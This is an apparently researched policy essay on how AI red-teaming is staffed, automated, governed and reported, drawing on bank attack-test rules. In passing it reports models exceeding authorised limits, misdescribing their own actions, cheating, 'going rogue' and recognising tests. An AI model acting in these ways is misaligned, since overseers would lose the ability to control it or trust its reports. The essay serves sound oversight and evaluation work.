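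*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) gives further reasons for caution when comparing human and automated attacks. Open contests attract many beginners, so the average human success rate can understate what an expert team would achieve. Programs also make many more attempts than people do, at a very different cost per attempt.

The case for using both human testers and automated programs is stronger than the case for using either alone. According to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025), people often miss strange-looking inputs that programs find with access to a model's internals. Programs do not find on their own some strategies that people invented, such as spreading a request over several turns, and these strategies often work on other models too. In tests of an automated system called *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), attacks invented by people succeeded 75 per cent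 of the time, those invented by the system 78 per cent, and the combined collection 82 per cent according to the paper's table or 86 per cent according to its text.

Programs also save people time writing code. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), also from Dreadnode, describes an AI agent that turned an operator's plain-language instructions into 674 attacks on a Meta model in about three hours. The paper reports an 85 per cent success rate, based on 573 "findings". But its table counts 401 full successes (59.5 per cent), 20 partial ones and 253 refusals, so at least 152 of the findings must be attacks that the table counts as refusals. Dheekonda and colleagues let human reviewers correct the judge's verdicts, but did not compare the agent's choice of attacks with an expert's.

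Dreadnode's website can check success automatically because the secret either appears or it doesn't. There is no such check for whether instructions for growing a virus would work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automation can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine can score easily. Specialists are therefore still needed to decide which threats matter, recognise new ones, and check the automated judge.

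A team can reduce the work of checking the judge by combining its marks with a small number of human labels. Suppose a judge marks 44 per cent of 10,000 answers as successful attacks. People then label 500 other answers from the same test and find 41 per cent successful, where the judge had marked 45 per cent. The team subtracts the four-point excess:

corrected rate = 44% − (45% − 41%) = 40%

If the judge was wrong about only 30 of the 500, the margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. Without the judge, people would have to label about 1,700 answers to match that. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, develop ways to divide a budget between cheap automatic ratings and costly accurate ones. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) combine automatic ratings with human labels to estimate performance on individual prompts when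 having people label everything would cost too much. Such methods save little when the judge's accuracy is close to chance or when successful attacks are very rare.

### Shared tools and shared results

Every team that tests agents needs software to run the tests, a secure place for the agents to work, and logs of what they did. In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, free software that covers much of this, and a companion collection now has more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to AISI, Apollo Research dropped its own software after a three-month trial because Inspect had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR also built its testing platform on Inspect.

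In 2026 AISI added an Engineering Playbook, which explains the surrounding infrastructure, including how to isolate untrusted code, control spending on calls to models, and host the largest open models. A small evaluator can adopt one part without the rest. The Playbook can save months of engineering, but the evaluator will still have to find its own subject experts, such as virologists.

Flaws in a shared test also affect everyone who uses it. Hugging Face describes an airline customer-service benchmark in which, as first designed, an agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. Assessing the quality of a test takes considerable resources and often expertise in its subject, according to *Lessons from Developing and Maintaining Open-Source AI Evaluations* (2025). Public questions can also end up in a model's training data and inflate its score, so evaluators need to keep some questions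 private.

Hugging Face argues that teams should share their full results, including detailed logs, because even modest reuse on the most expensive benchmarks would save more money than all the techniques for shrinking benchmarks combined. Developers, academics and auditors often pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, then publish only a score. If they also published the logs, the next team could spend its money on new questions. Red teams can share logs only within a trusted group, because the logs may contain working attacks.

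### Pooling people

Few developers need a virologist all year. Suppose 12 developers each release two major models a year, and each release needs 15 days of a virologist's time. Together they need 360 days, about the annual work of two people. A shared panel could supply this under one set of confidentiality rules. Timing would be the main difficulty, because four releases in the same month would need three virologists at once. Every developer would also share the panel's blind spots, so its membership should change regularly.

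Governments already borrow expertise in similar ways. CAISI has offered outsiders federal jobs and guest researcher arrangements, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and NIST also reports joint work with the British institute. Joint exercises could be especially useful for testing models in different languages, since no single institute is likely to employ native speakers of every language a model supports, and the network's members include Kenya, Japan and South Korea.

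Thurnherr and colleagues compare four ways to divide the work of writing evaluations. A government institute can write them itself, which protects classified information and keeps the work independent of developers, but uses many of its own staff. It can hire contractors to work alongside its staff, which requires more coordination. It can fund outside groups, which encourages new methods but gives it less control over quality. Or it can leave the work to the developer, which knows its model best but also has the strongest interest in a favourable result.

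Their criteria suggest that different groups should write the tests for different dangers. A government institute and its contractors could write the most sensitive weapons tests, while grants could pay for experimental methods. The chatbot company could write its own fraud tests with help from a bank's fraud team. Where a developer writes its own tests for a severe danger, someone else should be able to check them.

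### When old results can stand in for new ones

Developers can release models faster than experts can test them. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and GLM-5.3 on 14 August. If full testing takes several weeks, a team may barely finish one version before the next appears.

One solution is to rely on results from an earlier, similar model. In 2024 AISI was considering doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which would be available sooner than the final version, but how to define "sufficiently similar" was still an open scientific question. In a small experiment by peralice, one added line sharply reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 but not by Fable 5.1, which suggests that even successive versions can behave differently.

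Reusing an earlier version's test results is most defensible when the new version has had little further training and has the same tools, safeguards and users. The old tests must also have been strong enough, and nobody should have discovered an important new attack since. The team should then run the same automated attacks on both versions. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 2 to 4 per cent, the team needs about 1,140 independent attacks on each version.

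The team should compare each new version with the last one that experts tested fully. If each of five updates raises the attack success rate by two percentage points, no single update looks alarming, but the fifth version is ten points worse than the one the experts tested.

Test results showing that an earlier version of a model failed are safer to reuse than results showing that it passed. An attack that worked on the earlier version costs almost nothing to repeat, and if it still works, the experts can go straight to fixing the problem.

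### Forty expert-days

Suppose the chatbot company can pay for 40 expert-days and has four threat models: help with biological weapons, help with hacking, fraud, and dangerous medical advice. The simplest plan is to spend ten days on each.

The company could instead spend one day on each in a cheap screening round, in which an expert chooses the goals, a program runs the attacks and the expert checks a sample of the judge's marks. It keeps six days to retest any safeguards it changes, and divides the remaining 30 by a score:

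score = severity × chance that deeper testing would change the decision

The figures below are invented. In the screening round, the model refuses nearly every question about biology, so nobody knows what it could do if someone got past the refusals. The hacking results are mixed. In the fraud test, the model writes convincing scams, and the company decides to add safeguards whatever else the experts find. A few of the medical answers are doubtful.

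| Threat model | Even split, days | Severity (1–10) | Chance of changing the decision | Score | Screening plus deeper testing, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 10 | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1 + 15 |
| Hacking | 10 | 5 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1 + 10 |
| Medical advice | 10 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 + 3 |
| Fraud | 10 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 + 2 |
| Retests | 0 | – | – | – | 6 |

The company assigns few testing days to fraud now because it already knows enough to act, and it will probably spend most of the retest days on the new fraud safeguards.

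If a serious weakness exists and an expert has a 5 per cent chance of finding it each day, the chance of finding it within d days is 1 − 0.95^d. For biological weapons, the new plan raises that chance from 40 to 54 per cent. For medical advice, the chance that deeper testing finds the weakness falls from 40 to 14 per cent. Multiplying each chance by its score and adding the results gives a total of 2.54, up slightly from 2.41, even though the company has held back six days and already found the fraud problem.

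A hacker can't do a virologist's work, so the company would need to keep some specialists on call or use a shared panel. The plan also depends on how the company interprets the screening round. If it was reassured by the model's refusals about biology and put the chance of changing the decision at 0.05, it would spend only about four days on deeper testing for biological weapons under the same formula, and the chance of finding a weakness would fall to 20 per cent. The company should therefore set a minimum for its most severe threat before screening begins, perhaps ten days, and keep to it even if the light tests find nothing.

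## What keeps a company's tests of its own model honest?

A company that requires at least ten days of testing for biological weapons risks can drop that requirement when the release date gets close, and nobody outside may notice. The managers who pay for the tests also choose which threats to test, how many attempts to make and how to respond to the findings, and the company earns nothing from the model until they release it.

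Most red-teaming will probably stay inside companies because insiders have several advantages. They can attack unfinished versions during training, long before an outsider is likely to see the model. They can work on a version without safeguards, and they know what data the model was trained on and where its predecessor was weak. If they find a way to extract instructions for a weapon, few people learn of it. They can also attack a new safeguard the day after an engineer adds it, without negotiating a contract.

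Internal tests can also stop a release. In late September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) reported that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within authorised limits and described its own actions accurately. The decision was probably expensive. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026) reported that observers had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. The case shows that a developer can act on bad news from its own staff, but we can't infer from it how often companies release models despite similar news, since they have little reason to announce that.

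### Who pays for a delay

In the earlier fraud example, the chatbot caused £12 million of extra losses. Suppose the company could prevent all of them by delaying release for two weeks to build a safeguard, at a cost of £3 million in lost sales. The delay is clearly worthwhile for society as a whole. But if the company expects to bear only a tenth of the victims' losses, through lawsuits and departing customers, the delay saves it £1.2 million and costs it £3 million, so it does better by releasing now.

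This incentive can affect the results without anyone falsifying anything. A manager can choose the narrower instructions, the judge that misses more successes, or the counting rule that turns 25 per cent into 1 per cent, and defend each choice as reasonable. Testers have a conflict of interest too, because they may own shares in the company and must keep working with colleagues whose launch they have delayed.

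### What red-teamers say about their employers

The most detailed evidence on these pressures comes from China. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who did red-teaming or worked closely with it, including company staff, contractors, university researchers and a product manager. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. Two early interviews helped shape the questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average.

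Red-teaming tended to start late. In eleven accounts it began only after developers had built the software, and in four it began just before the public release. A serious finding at either stage means expensive rework. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later.

Another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system through a back door and paused the sensors connected to it. The team also generated fake disaster reports. Managers at first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, but later they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not fix the weakness, which lay in the system's architecture.

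Both of these testers worked for outsourcing firms. Hiring contractors therefore doesn't remove the conflict of interest if the people who want the model released still direct the work.

Red teams also tended to be small and junior. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Legal requirements didn't necessarily give them more influence. An engineer at an online retailer said the company did not want to be the least compliant in its industry but would "aim to be the second least", since regulators were unlikely to single it out. An outside expert tested a government chatbot using a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, writing prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

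One researcher said that red-teamers who know how the developers trained a model look for faults in that process and become less creative. This problem is unrelated to money, and it complicates one of the main arguments for internal testing, which is that internal testers have inside knowledge.

Seventeen interviews can show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are. More than half the participants had under a year's experience of red-teaming, and five were university researchers. Products such as a virtual make-up app are also very different from frontier models. The accounts leave out the managers' side, and there can be good reasons to halt an attack on working weather sensors.

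### A resignation at OpenAI

David Robinson, a more senior insider, made a related complaint in the United States. He led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026.

Robinson called OpenAI's culture "broken". He argued that the company releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, an approach that "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). Those failures grow as the models become more capable. He also cited OpenAI's failure to prevent its AI from "going rogue" during testing, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level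 Safeguards* (2026).

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the staffer thought OpenAI was moving too fast from launch to launch to take enough care. He did not blame his former colleagues, whom he described as smart and hard-working. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

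An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. The company also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

This is one former employee's judgement, and OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days earlier. But Robinson knew better than almost anyone how the company turned its test results into published reports. His complaint also suggests that honest staff aren't enough on their own, because if a launch schedule leaves a week for testing, testers can report all their findings truthfully and still miss most of what matters.

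### From CBEST to an EU law

Banks and their regulators have worked on a similar problem for more than a decade. A bank's security staff may not want to find flaws in their own defences, and ordinary tests of one system at a time don't show how a real intruder would move between them. In 2014 the Bank of England started CBEST, a scheme in which private firms attack a bank's live systems with its permission, imitating criminals or hostile states known to threaten banks. An industry body, CREST, accredits the firms.

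The Dutch central bank developed its own version, called TIBER, and in May 2018 the European Central Bank (ECB) published a common framework, TIBER-EU. The EU then made such tests compulsory for selected financial firms through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), adopted in December 2022. DORA has applied since January 2025, about eleven years after the first British scheme. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), TIBER-EU is a non-binding guide to meeting the binding requirements set by DORA and its technical standards.

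### One test from notice to attestation

The testing rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) apply to a payment company that has handled more than €150 billion in each of the past two years, unless the authority decides that a test isn't justified.

The authority first notifies the company that it must hold a test. Within three months the company submits a project plan, names someone to lead the exercise, picks a code name and states whether it wants to use its own testers. A small control team then manages the test in secret, because the staff who defend the company's systems would be more alert than usual if they knew about it.

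Within six months of the notice, the company submits a document listing the critical functions the testers will attack, such as the system that releases payments. Both its management body and the authority must approve the list. An outside threat intelligence provider then studies who might attack the company and how, which typically takes about four weeks. The provider proposes scenarios, and the control team's leader selects at least three, of which at most one may be based on a speculative future threat.

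Next the testers write a detailed plan, and they can't begin until the control team and the authority have approved it. Later changes to the targets or timetable also need approval. The attack lasts at least 12 weeks, with progress reports at least weekly. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that they can test what lies behind the first barrier even if they didn't have time to break it.

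When the attack ends, the defenders learn that it was a test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack to write their own report and replay the attack step by step with the testers. Once the authority accepts both reports as complete, the company has eight weeks to submit a summary and a plan to fix each weakness.

If the company uses all the time it has and attacks for the minimum 12 weeks, the whole process takes about 60 weeks:

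26 (preparation) + 4 (threat intelligence) + 12 (attack) + 10 (reports and replay) + 8 (summary and repair plan) = 60

The authority's approvals take additional time. At the end, the authority issues an attestation that the company carried out the test as the law requires. A company can receive one even if the testers reached the payment system, but may not if it ran the test poorly. The ECB can end a non-compliant test and order a new one, and in exceptional cases it can refuse the attestation.

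Regulators have made attack tests compulsory but set no pass mark. They judge how well the firm ran the test, then hold the firm to a plan for fixing what the testers found. This gives the firm much less reason to want a clean result.

### When a firm may use its own testers

Articles 26 and 27 of DORA allow financial firms to use internal testers under tight conditions. Under Article 27, as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the authority must approve their use, verify that the financial firm has enough dedicated resources, and ensure that it avoids conflicts of interest while designing and running the test. The threat intelligence provider must be external.

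The Commission's technical standards also require the internal team to have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the firm or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. The firm must have a written policy for judging their competence and conflicts of interest, and must disclose in its reports that it used internal testers.

Article 26 of DORA requires external testers for every third test. A team that mixes insiders and outsiders counts as internal, so a firm can't satisfy the rule by adding one consultant. Firms normally have to test at least every three years, so one that used its own staff whenever it could might go nine years between external tests. According to *Choosing a DORA TLPT provider*, an anonymous guide to the rules, the significant banks under ECB supervision may not use internal testers at all.

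Under the banking rules, a firm that can't find qualified outsiders may, in exceptional circumstances, hire people who don't meet the criteria if it takes steps to reduce the added risk. The EU code of practice for AI makes a similar allowance for shortages, but under the banking rules the authority reviews the evidence before the firm signs the contract and can block the choice.

### What carries over to AI

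The most useful feature to copy is the division of labour. A firm's own staff may carry out the attack, but an outsider identifies the threats and someone other than the testers approves the plan. The chatbot company could pay a fraud investigator and a virologist for a few days each to write the threat models, then have its own staff spend weeks on the attacks. This would take little of the scarce experts' time and make it harder for the company to leave out threats it would rather not examine.

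The "helpful-only" models described earlier, which rarely refuse, are already a kind of leg-up. A company could also keep a test secret from the employees who watch for misuse, to see whether they notice a simulated fraudster. Employees who know about a test might behave differently, as might a model that recognises one, though it is easier to hide a test from staff than from the model.

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, argue that AI red-teaming should become a specialised branch of computer-security red-teaming. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in either the model or the software around it, so testers need to cover both. AI red teams could also borrow formal rules of engagement from security red teams. In a comparison of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on security red teams, none of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when testers and owners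 usually agree on goals and limits.

Opponents of a merger reply that AI differs too much from other software, and that security procedures would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. This disagreement hardly matters to the question of who chooses the threats and who approves the plan, but it matters more for the tests themselves, where banks have several advantages.

A threat intelligence provider can study past attacks on banks, but there is no comparable record of people using chatbots to build biological weapons. Security tests also tend to give clearer results, and the flaws they find are easier to fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that many well-known weaknesses in AI systems have no known fix, and that developers often can't tell why a particular failure occurred. Developers may therefore have to rely on several layers of protection instead of removing the fault.

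Banks also have a stronger incentive than AI developers to want demanding tests, because a bank suffers directly when criminals break in. Much of the harm from a chatbot falls on people who have never dealt with the company that made it, so AI developers need stronger safeguards against lenient tests than banks do.

The 60-week timetable can't carry over, because the process would finish long after customers had moved to a newer model. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, added two more GPT-6 models later that month and planned GPT-6.1 for October. An authority could instead approve a developer's general testing plan once a year and let the developer apply it to each release. For a developer with two major releases a year, an external test of every third one would come every 18 months.

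### Effective challenge

Internal testers should provide what American bank regulators call "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to apply it to the mathematical models they use for purposes such as pricing loans and estimating losses. Guidance of this kind never had the force of a regulation, so its value here is as a definition.

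According to the regulators, effective challenge depends on the challengers' incentives, competence and influence. Their incentives are better when they are separate from the people who build the model, and when their pay and the company's culture reward criticism. Competence means enough technical knowledge to criticise the model well. Influence comes from formal authority, standing in the organisation and support from senior management.

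A team can have two of these and still fail. The four interns in the Chinese study may have been excellent at breaking chatbots, but they were in no position to delay a launch. A senior executive could delay a launch but might not understand the findings. The safeguards below mostly protect incentives and influence, because reporting lines and budget rules can't make an incompetent tester competent.

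### Independence and a plan fixed in advance

If the head of the chatbot product also manages the red team, she can decide how harshly it tests and who sees the results. A **reporting line outside the product team** prevents this. For example, the red team could report to a chief risk officer, and the testers' pay and promotion could be independent of launch dates. This would have helped the tester whose boss wanted the defenders to win, unless the new boss also wanted that.

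A separate safety department can become a formality if its head answers to the executive in charge of releases. It can also be so isolated that it gets access to the model late and hears about design changes after everyone else. Testers need daily contact with the engineers, but the engineers shouldn't decide what gets tested or write the testers' appraisals.

A company that **fixes its test plan before seeing the results** can't choose whichever measure looks best. The plan should state the threat models, the goals, the number of tries, the judge, the counting rule and the result that would delay the release.

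A test plan doesn't constrain a company if it requires only "appropriate adversarial testing", sets a threshold so high that no model could reach it, or lets managers amend it without explanation. Someone outside the product team should hold a dated copy and record every change. The engineers shouldn't see the specific attacks in advance, because they could train the model to refuse those and little else. Ren and colleagues describe a version of this problem in which defenders who know the expected categories of attack strengthen the system against them beforehand.

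A plan that is too rigid would also do harm, because good red-teamers need room to follow up surprises. The company could fix the plan for three quarters of the testing time and leave the rest open. A severe failure found in the open part should count as much as one found in the planned part.

### Time, escalation and written answers

When a project runs late, companies can easily cut testing to save money. The product team also wants the computing power that testers need. A **protected budget and time allowance** stops the product team from taking back that computing power, or the testers' days, without approval from someone more senior. An engineer in the Chinese study said that companies trying to catch up with the leaders care mainly about avoiding mistakes and keeping their users.

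A company can grant the full testing allowance and still undermine it by delaying access to the model. Suppose it gives five specialists 20 working days, or 100 expert-days, but they spend the first 15 days waiting for a working version, which leaves 25 expert-days. If each expert-day has a 5 per cent chance of revealing a serious weakness, as in the previous section's example, the chance of finding it falls from more than 99 per cent to 72 per cent. The allowance should start running when the testers have the access they need, and stop if the company takes that access away or replaces the model with a substantially different one.

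A **right to escalate** lets testers take a serious finding to a person or committee with the power to delay the release, such as a safety committee of the board, if their manager won't act on it. In a bank's test, the authority's own test manager can report a problem to the ECB, but testers inside an AI company usually have to report problems themselves.

The right to escalate findings to a committee is of little use if the committee meets only after the launch, or if the last person to use that right lost a promotion. If nobody escalates anything for two years, managers may have handled every problem well, or staff may have been afraid to complain. The company could test this by planting a weakness in a test version of the model, telling only the committee, and seeing whether the finding reaches the committee.

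The right people can also receive test results and do nothing about them. Requiring **written answers to findings** forces someone to decide how to respond. The banking rules are a good template because the firm's repair plan must address each weakness separately. For each one, the firm describes the fault, analyses its root cause, proposes a remedy with an expected completion date, names the staff responsible, and sets out the risk of doing nothing. For the chatbot, an entry might record that scam requests in Portuguese often succeed and that the cause is unknown. It would name the engineer responsible for a new filter and give a date for the red team to attack it.

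The easiest way to defeat this safeguard is to write "risk accepted" beside every difficult finding. Accepting a risk is sometimes right, since no company can fix everything, but the person who accepts it should sign the entry, give reasons and set a date to review it. The testers who found the weakness should decide whether a repair worked, because the engineer who made the repair has an incentive to declare it finished.

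### Whistleblowers

All these safeguards depend on managers who follow the rules, and **whistleblower protection** is for cases where they don't. California's SB 53 covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the act or a catastrophic risk that creates a specific and substantial danger to the public. They can report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or people in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

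SB 53's whistleblower protection works best when a company makes precise promises in its safety framework, because an employee can then report a clear breach without proving that the model is dangerous. The law may not protect a tester whose warnings about fraud are ignored, because ordinary fraud falls outside its definition of catastrophic risk.

The California clause covers employees, so it may not protect contractors like the two outsourced testers in the Chinese study. It also does not cover magazine essays like the one Robinson wrote after he had decided to leave. Illinois's SB 315 also protects whistleblowers, whose reports could supplement the state's annual audits.

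A company can comply with such a law and still discourage people from using it. An anonymous channel does little to hide a tester's identity when only five people took part in the test. Staff may also be unsure which reports are lawful and which count as leaks. Bot Mutiny noted reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Such a dismissal doesn't make them whistleblowers, and a developer has good reason not to disclose attacks that work. But a tester with evidence of a dangerous weakness needs to know in advance who may see it. A company that wants such reports can give every tester, including contractors, a written list of the officials and colleagues who may receive them and a secure way to send the details of the attack.

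## What should a test report contain, and who should see it?

Customers, researchers and regulators normally learn about a company's tests from the model report it publishes with a new model, also called a model card or system card. If the company reports that 6 per cent of attacks on a chatbot succeeded, it has to describe how it got the figure, because readers have no standard method to look up. A car maker's report can be brief, because anyone who reads that a car passed UN Regulation No. 94 can look up the crash speed, the barrier and the dummies.

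Even benchmarks, which are much easier to repeat than red-teaming, need this description. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that supposedly identical evaluations can produce scores up to 20 percentage points apart. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face traced conflicting scores for the same Llama model to differences in the software that ran the test.

The choice of answer format can also hide progress on a dangerous skill. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3 scored 59 per cent on a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, the same as the earlier model o1. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on a harder version that requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 per cent while o1 scored 35 per cent. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do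 model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have reached its ceiling. OpenAI had disclosed the format, and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended method, so this wasn't concealment, but few readers would have known that the format mattered.

### What readers get wrong when details are missing

For the chatbot company's fraud tests, a useful report would cover at least nine items.

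| Item | What a reader may wrongly conclude without it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A test that imitated a lone beginner also covers organised criminals |
| Model version | Results from an earlier version apply to the one on sale |
| Safeguards on or off | A model that refused to write scams is unable to write them |
| Testers' instructions | The team looked for every kind of fraud, when its manager asked only about bank scams |
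| Elicitation effort | A model that resisted one try will resist 50 |
| Judge and its error rates | Every marked success is real, and the judge missed none |
| Sample size and uncertainty | A gap of a few points between two models is a real difference |
| Failures found | A low average means that nothing serious happened |
| What the team did not test | The model is safe in languages that the report doesn't mention |

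Refusals can badly distort a score. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35 and 90 per cent of the questions in some of its biology tests. If a model refuses 60 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the other 40 correctly, its raw score is 36 per cent, but its score on the questions it attempted is 90 per cent. A report should give both figures, because the second is a better guide to what someone could get after a jailbreak but may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions.

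Readers also need something to compare the scores with. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in biology and chemistry with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved but not whether it had become dangerous. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison favours the model because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

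*What information should AI evaluators share?*, 2026 advice from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), illustrates the effect of sample size with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better.

ISED also asks evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omit both these disclosures and the auditors' backgrounds. For red-teaming in biology, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends describing the participants' expertise and their experience with the model in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*. These details matter because a failed attack by five virologists who had never tried to jailbreak a chatbot is much weaker evidence of safety than a failed attack by a team that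 also includes experienced jailbreakers.

A sentence about the limits of a test can prevent a serious misreading. In the system card for its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI reported error rates on conversations it had chosen because its existing models handled them badly. It added that the rates were "not representative of average production traffic". Without that warning, a journalist could have reported the rates as the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

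### One sentence, repaired

Suppose the chatbot company's report contains this sentence:

> Extensive red-teaming by experts confirmed that our model is robust against attempts to generate fraudulent content.

"Extensive", "experts" and "robust" could each mean almost anything. A repaired version, with invented figures, takes a paragraph:

> Two outside fraud investigators and three of our staff spent 20 working days trying to get version 3.2, with its safeguards on, to write scams for a fraudster with a free account. We asked them to concentrate on messages that impersonate banks, in English and Portuguese. They tried 150 goals in each language, 50 times per goal, and we counted a goal as a success if any answer was usable. An AI judge marked 41 of the 300 goals as successes. The investigators confirmed 27 of these, 6 in English and 21 in Portuguese, which is 9 per cent of all goals (95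 per cent confidence interval 6 to 13). They also read 500 randomly chosen answers that the judge had marked as failures, and found none usable. Before the test, we decided to delay the release if more than 10 per cent of goals succeeded. We did not test other languages, voice calls or romance scams.

The new version makes the company look worse, and it lets readers dispute the result. The confidence interval extends past the company's own 10 per cent limit. The success rate in Portuguese was 14 per cent, and the company met its limit only by combining the two languages. The 500 clean answers can't rule out that 0.6 per cent of the answers the judge marked as failures were usable. With nearly 15,000 such answers, that would be about 90 usable scams, possibly from dozens of goals that the company counted as failures.

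### How actual reports measure up

The government institutes in the international network agree that reporting should be transparent and repeatable, according to the AI Security Institute. They have left open what evaluators should share and how flexible a reporting template should be.

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), provides the most detailed checklist so far, drawing on advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria, from the threat model to the interpretation of results, and a developer's report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each. The report itself has to include the required information, even if the benchmark's original paper already does.

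Several of the criteria address the pressures on internal testers. The developer should state how long its safety team had to consider the results before release, and whether anyone seriously disagreed about what the results meant. It should state what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had committed to that in advance. In an invented example, before testing begins, a developer tells the British and American government institutes that it will raise the model's risk rating if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40 per cent of the time, and another is that novices' performance rises by at least 30 percentage points.

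STREAM grades how well a developer describes a test, so a useless test could get top marks if it were fully described. It was written for benchmarks in chemistry and biology. McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to matter for red-teaming too, but warn that they aren't sufficient. A red-team version would need a criterion for reporting the testers' instructions, for example, because these can change what a team finds.

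Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write STREAM, applied it to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which date from spring 2025, before the standard existed. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion in full or in part for at least one test, but no single test met nearly that many. The best-described test of Claude Opus 4 met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best for Gemini met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of the elicitation or concrete conditions that would have changed the conclusion. For one private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a procedure.

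These scores are the judgement of three people, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports are also old now, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. But they chose companies that were already among the most open, and some other companies had published no report for their flagship models.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined far more results in much less depth. It used software to gather about 102,000 public benchmark results for 5,816 models into one database. For 96.5 per cent of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the database lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the randomness of the model's answers or their maximum length. In 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' entries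 contained 16.6 per cent of these settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

Tests were rarely repeated by another party, since 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare scores from several organisations, the scores differed by more than their 5 per cent threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons.

Their figure for documentation looks even worse, but it is less reliable. The median benchmark had only three of the 28 recommended fields filled in, or 10.7 per cent. However, the database had matching descriptive records for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so many fields may be blank because the software didn't find the information, rather than because nobody had published it. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the project, treats an absent field as "a claim not made". A regulator could likewise give a developer no credit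 for a test condition it doesn't report.

Public databases also miss most internal testing. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), a study of people who develop safety benchmarks, found that companies rely heavily on internal evaluations but rarely share them or let outsiders examine them. Companies use red-team findings and user logs to keep these tests up to date, but seldom document how they do this. The study recommends that they publish at least a general description of their methods, which would not reveal any attacks.

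### What to hold back

To let others repeat a red-team test exactly, a company would have to publish the attacks that worked, and anyone could then use them. ISED advises being as open as possible by default but withholding three kinds of material: dangerous content in the test questions, attack methods that would help someone misuse a model, and questions that could end up in the training data of later models. Evaluators can instead describe how they built and checked a dataset, or give made-up examples.

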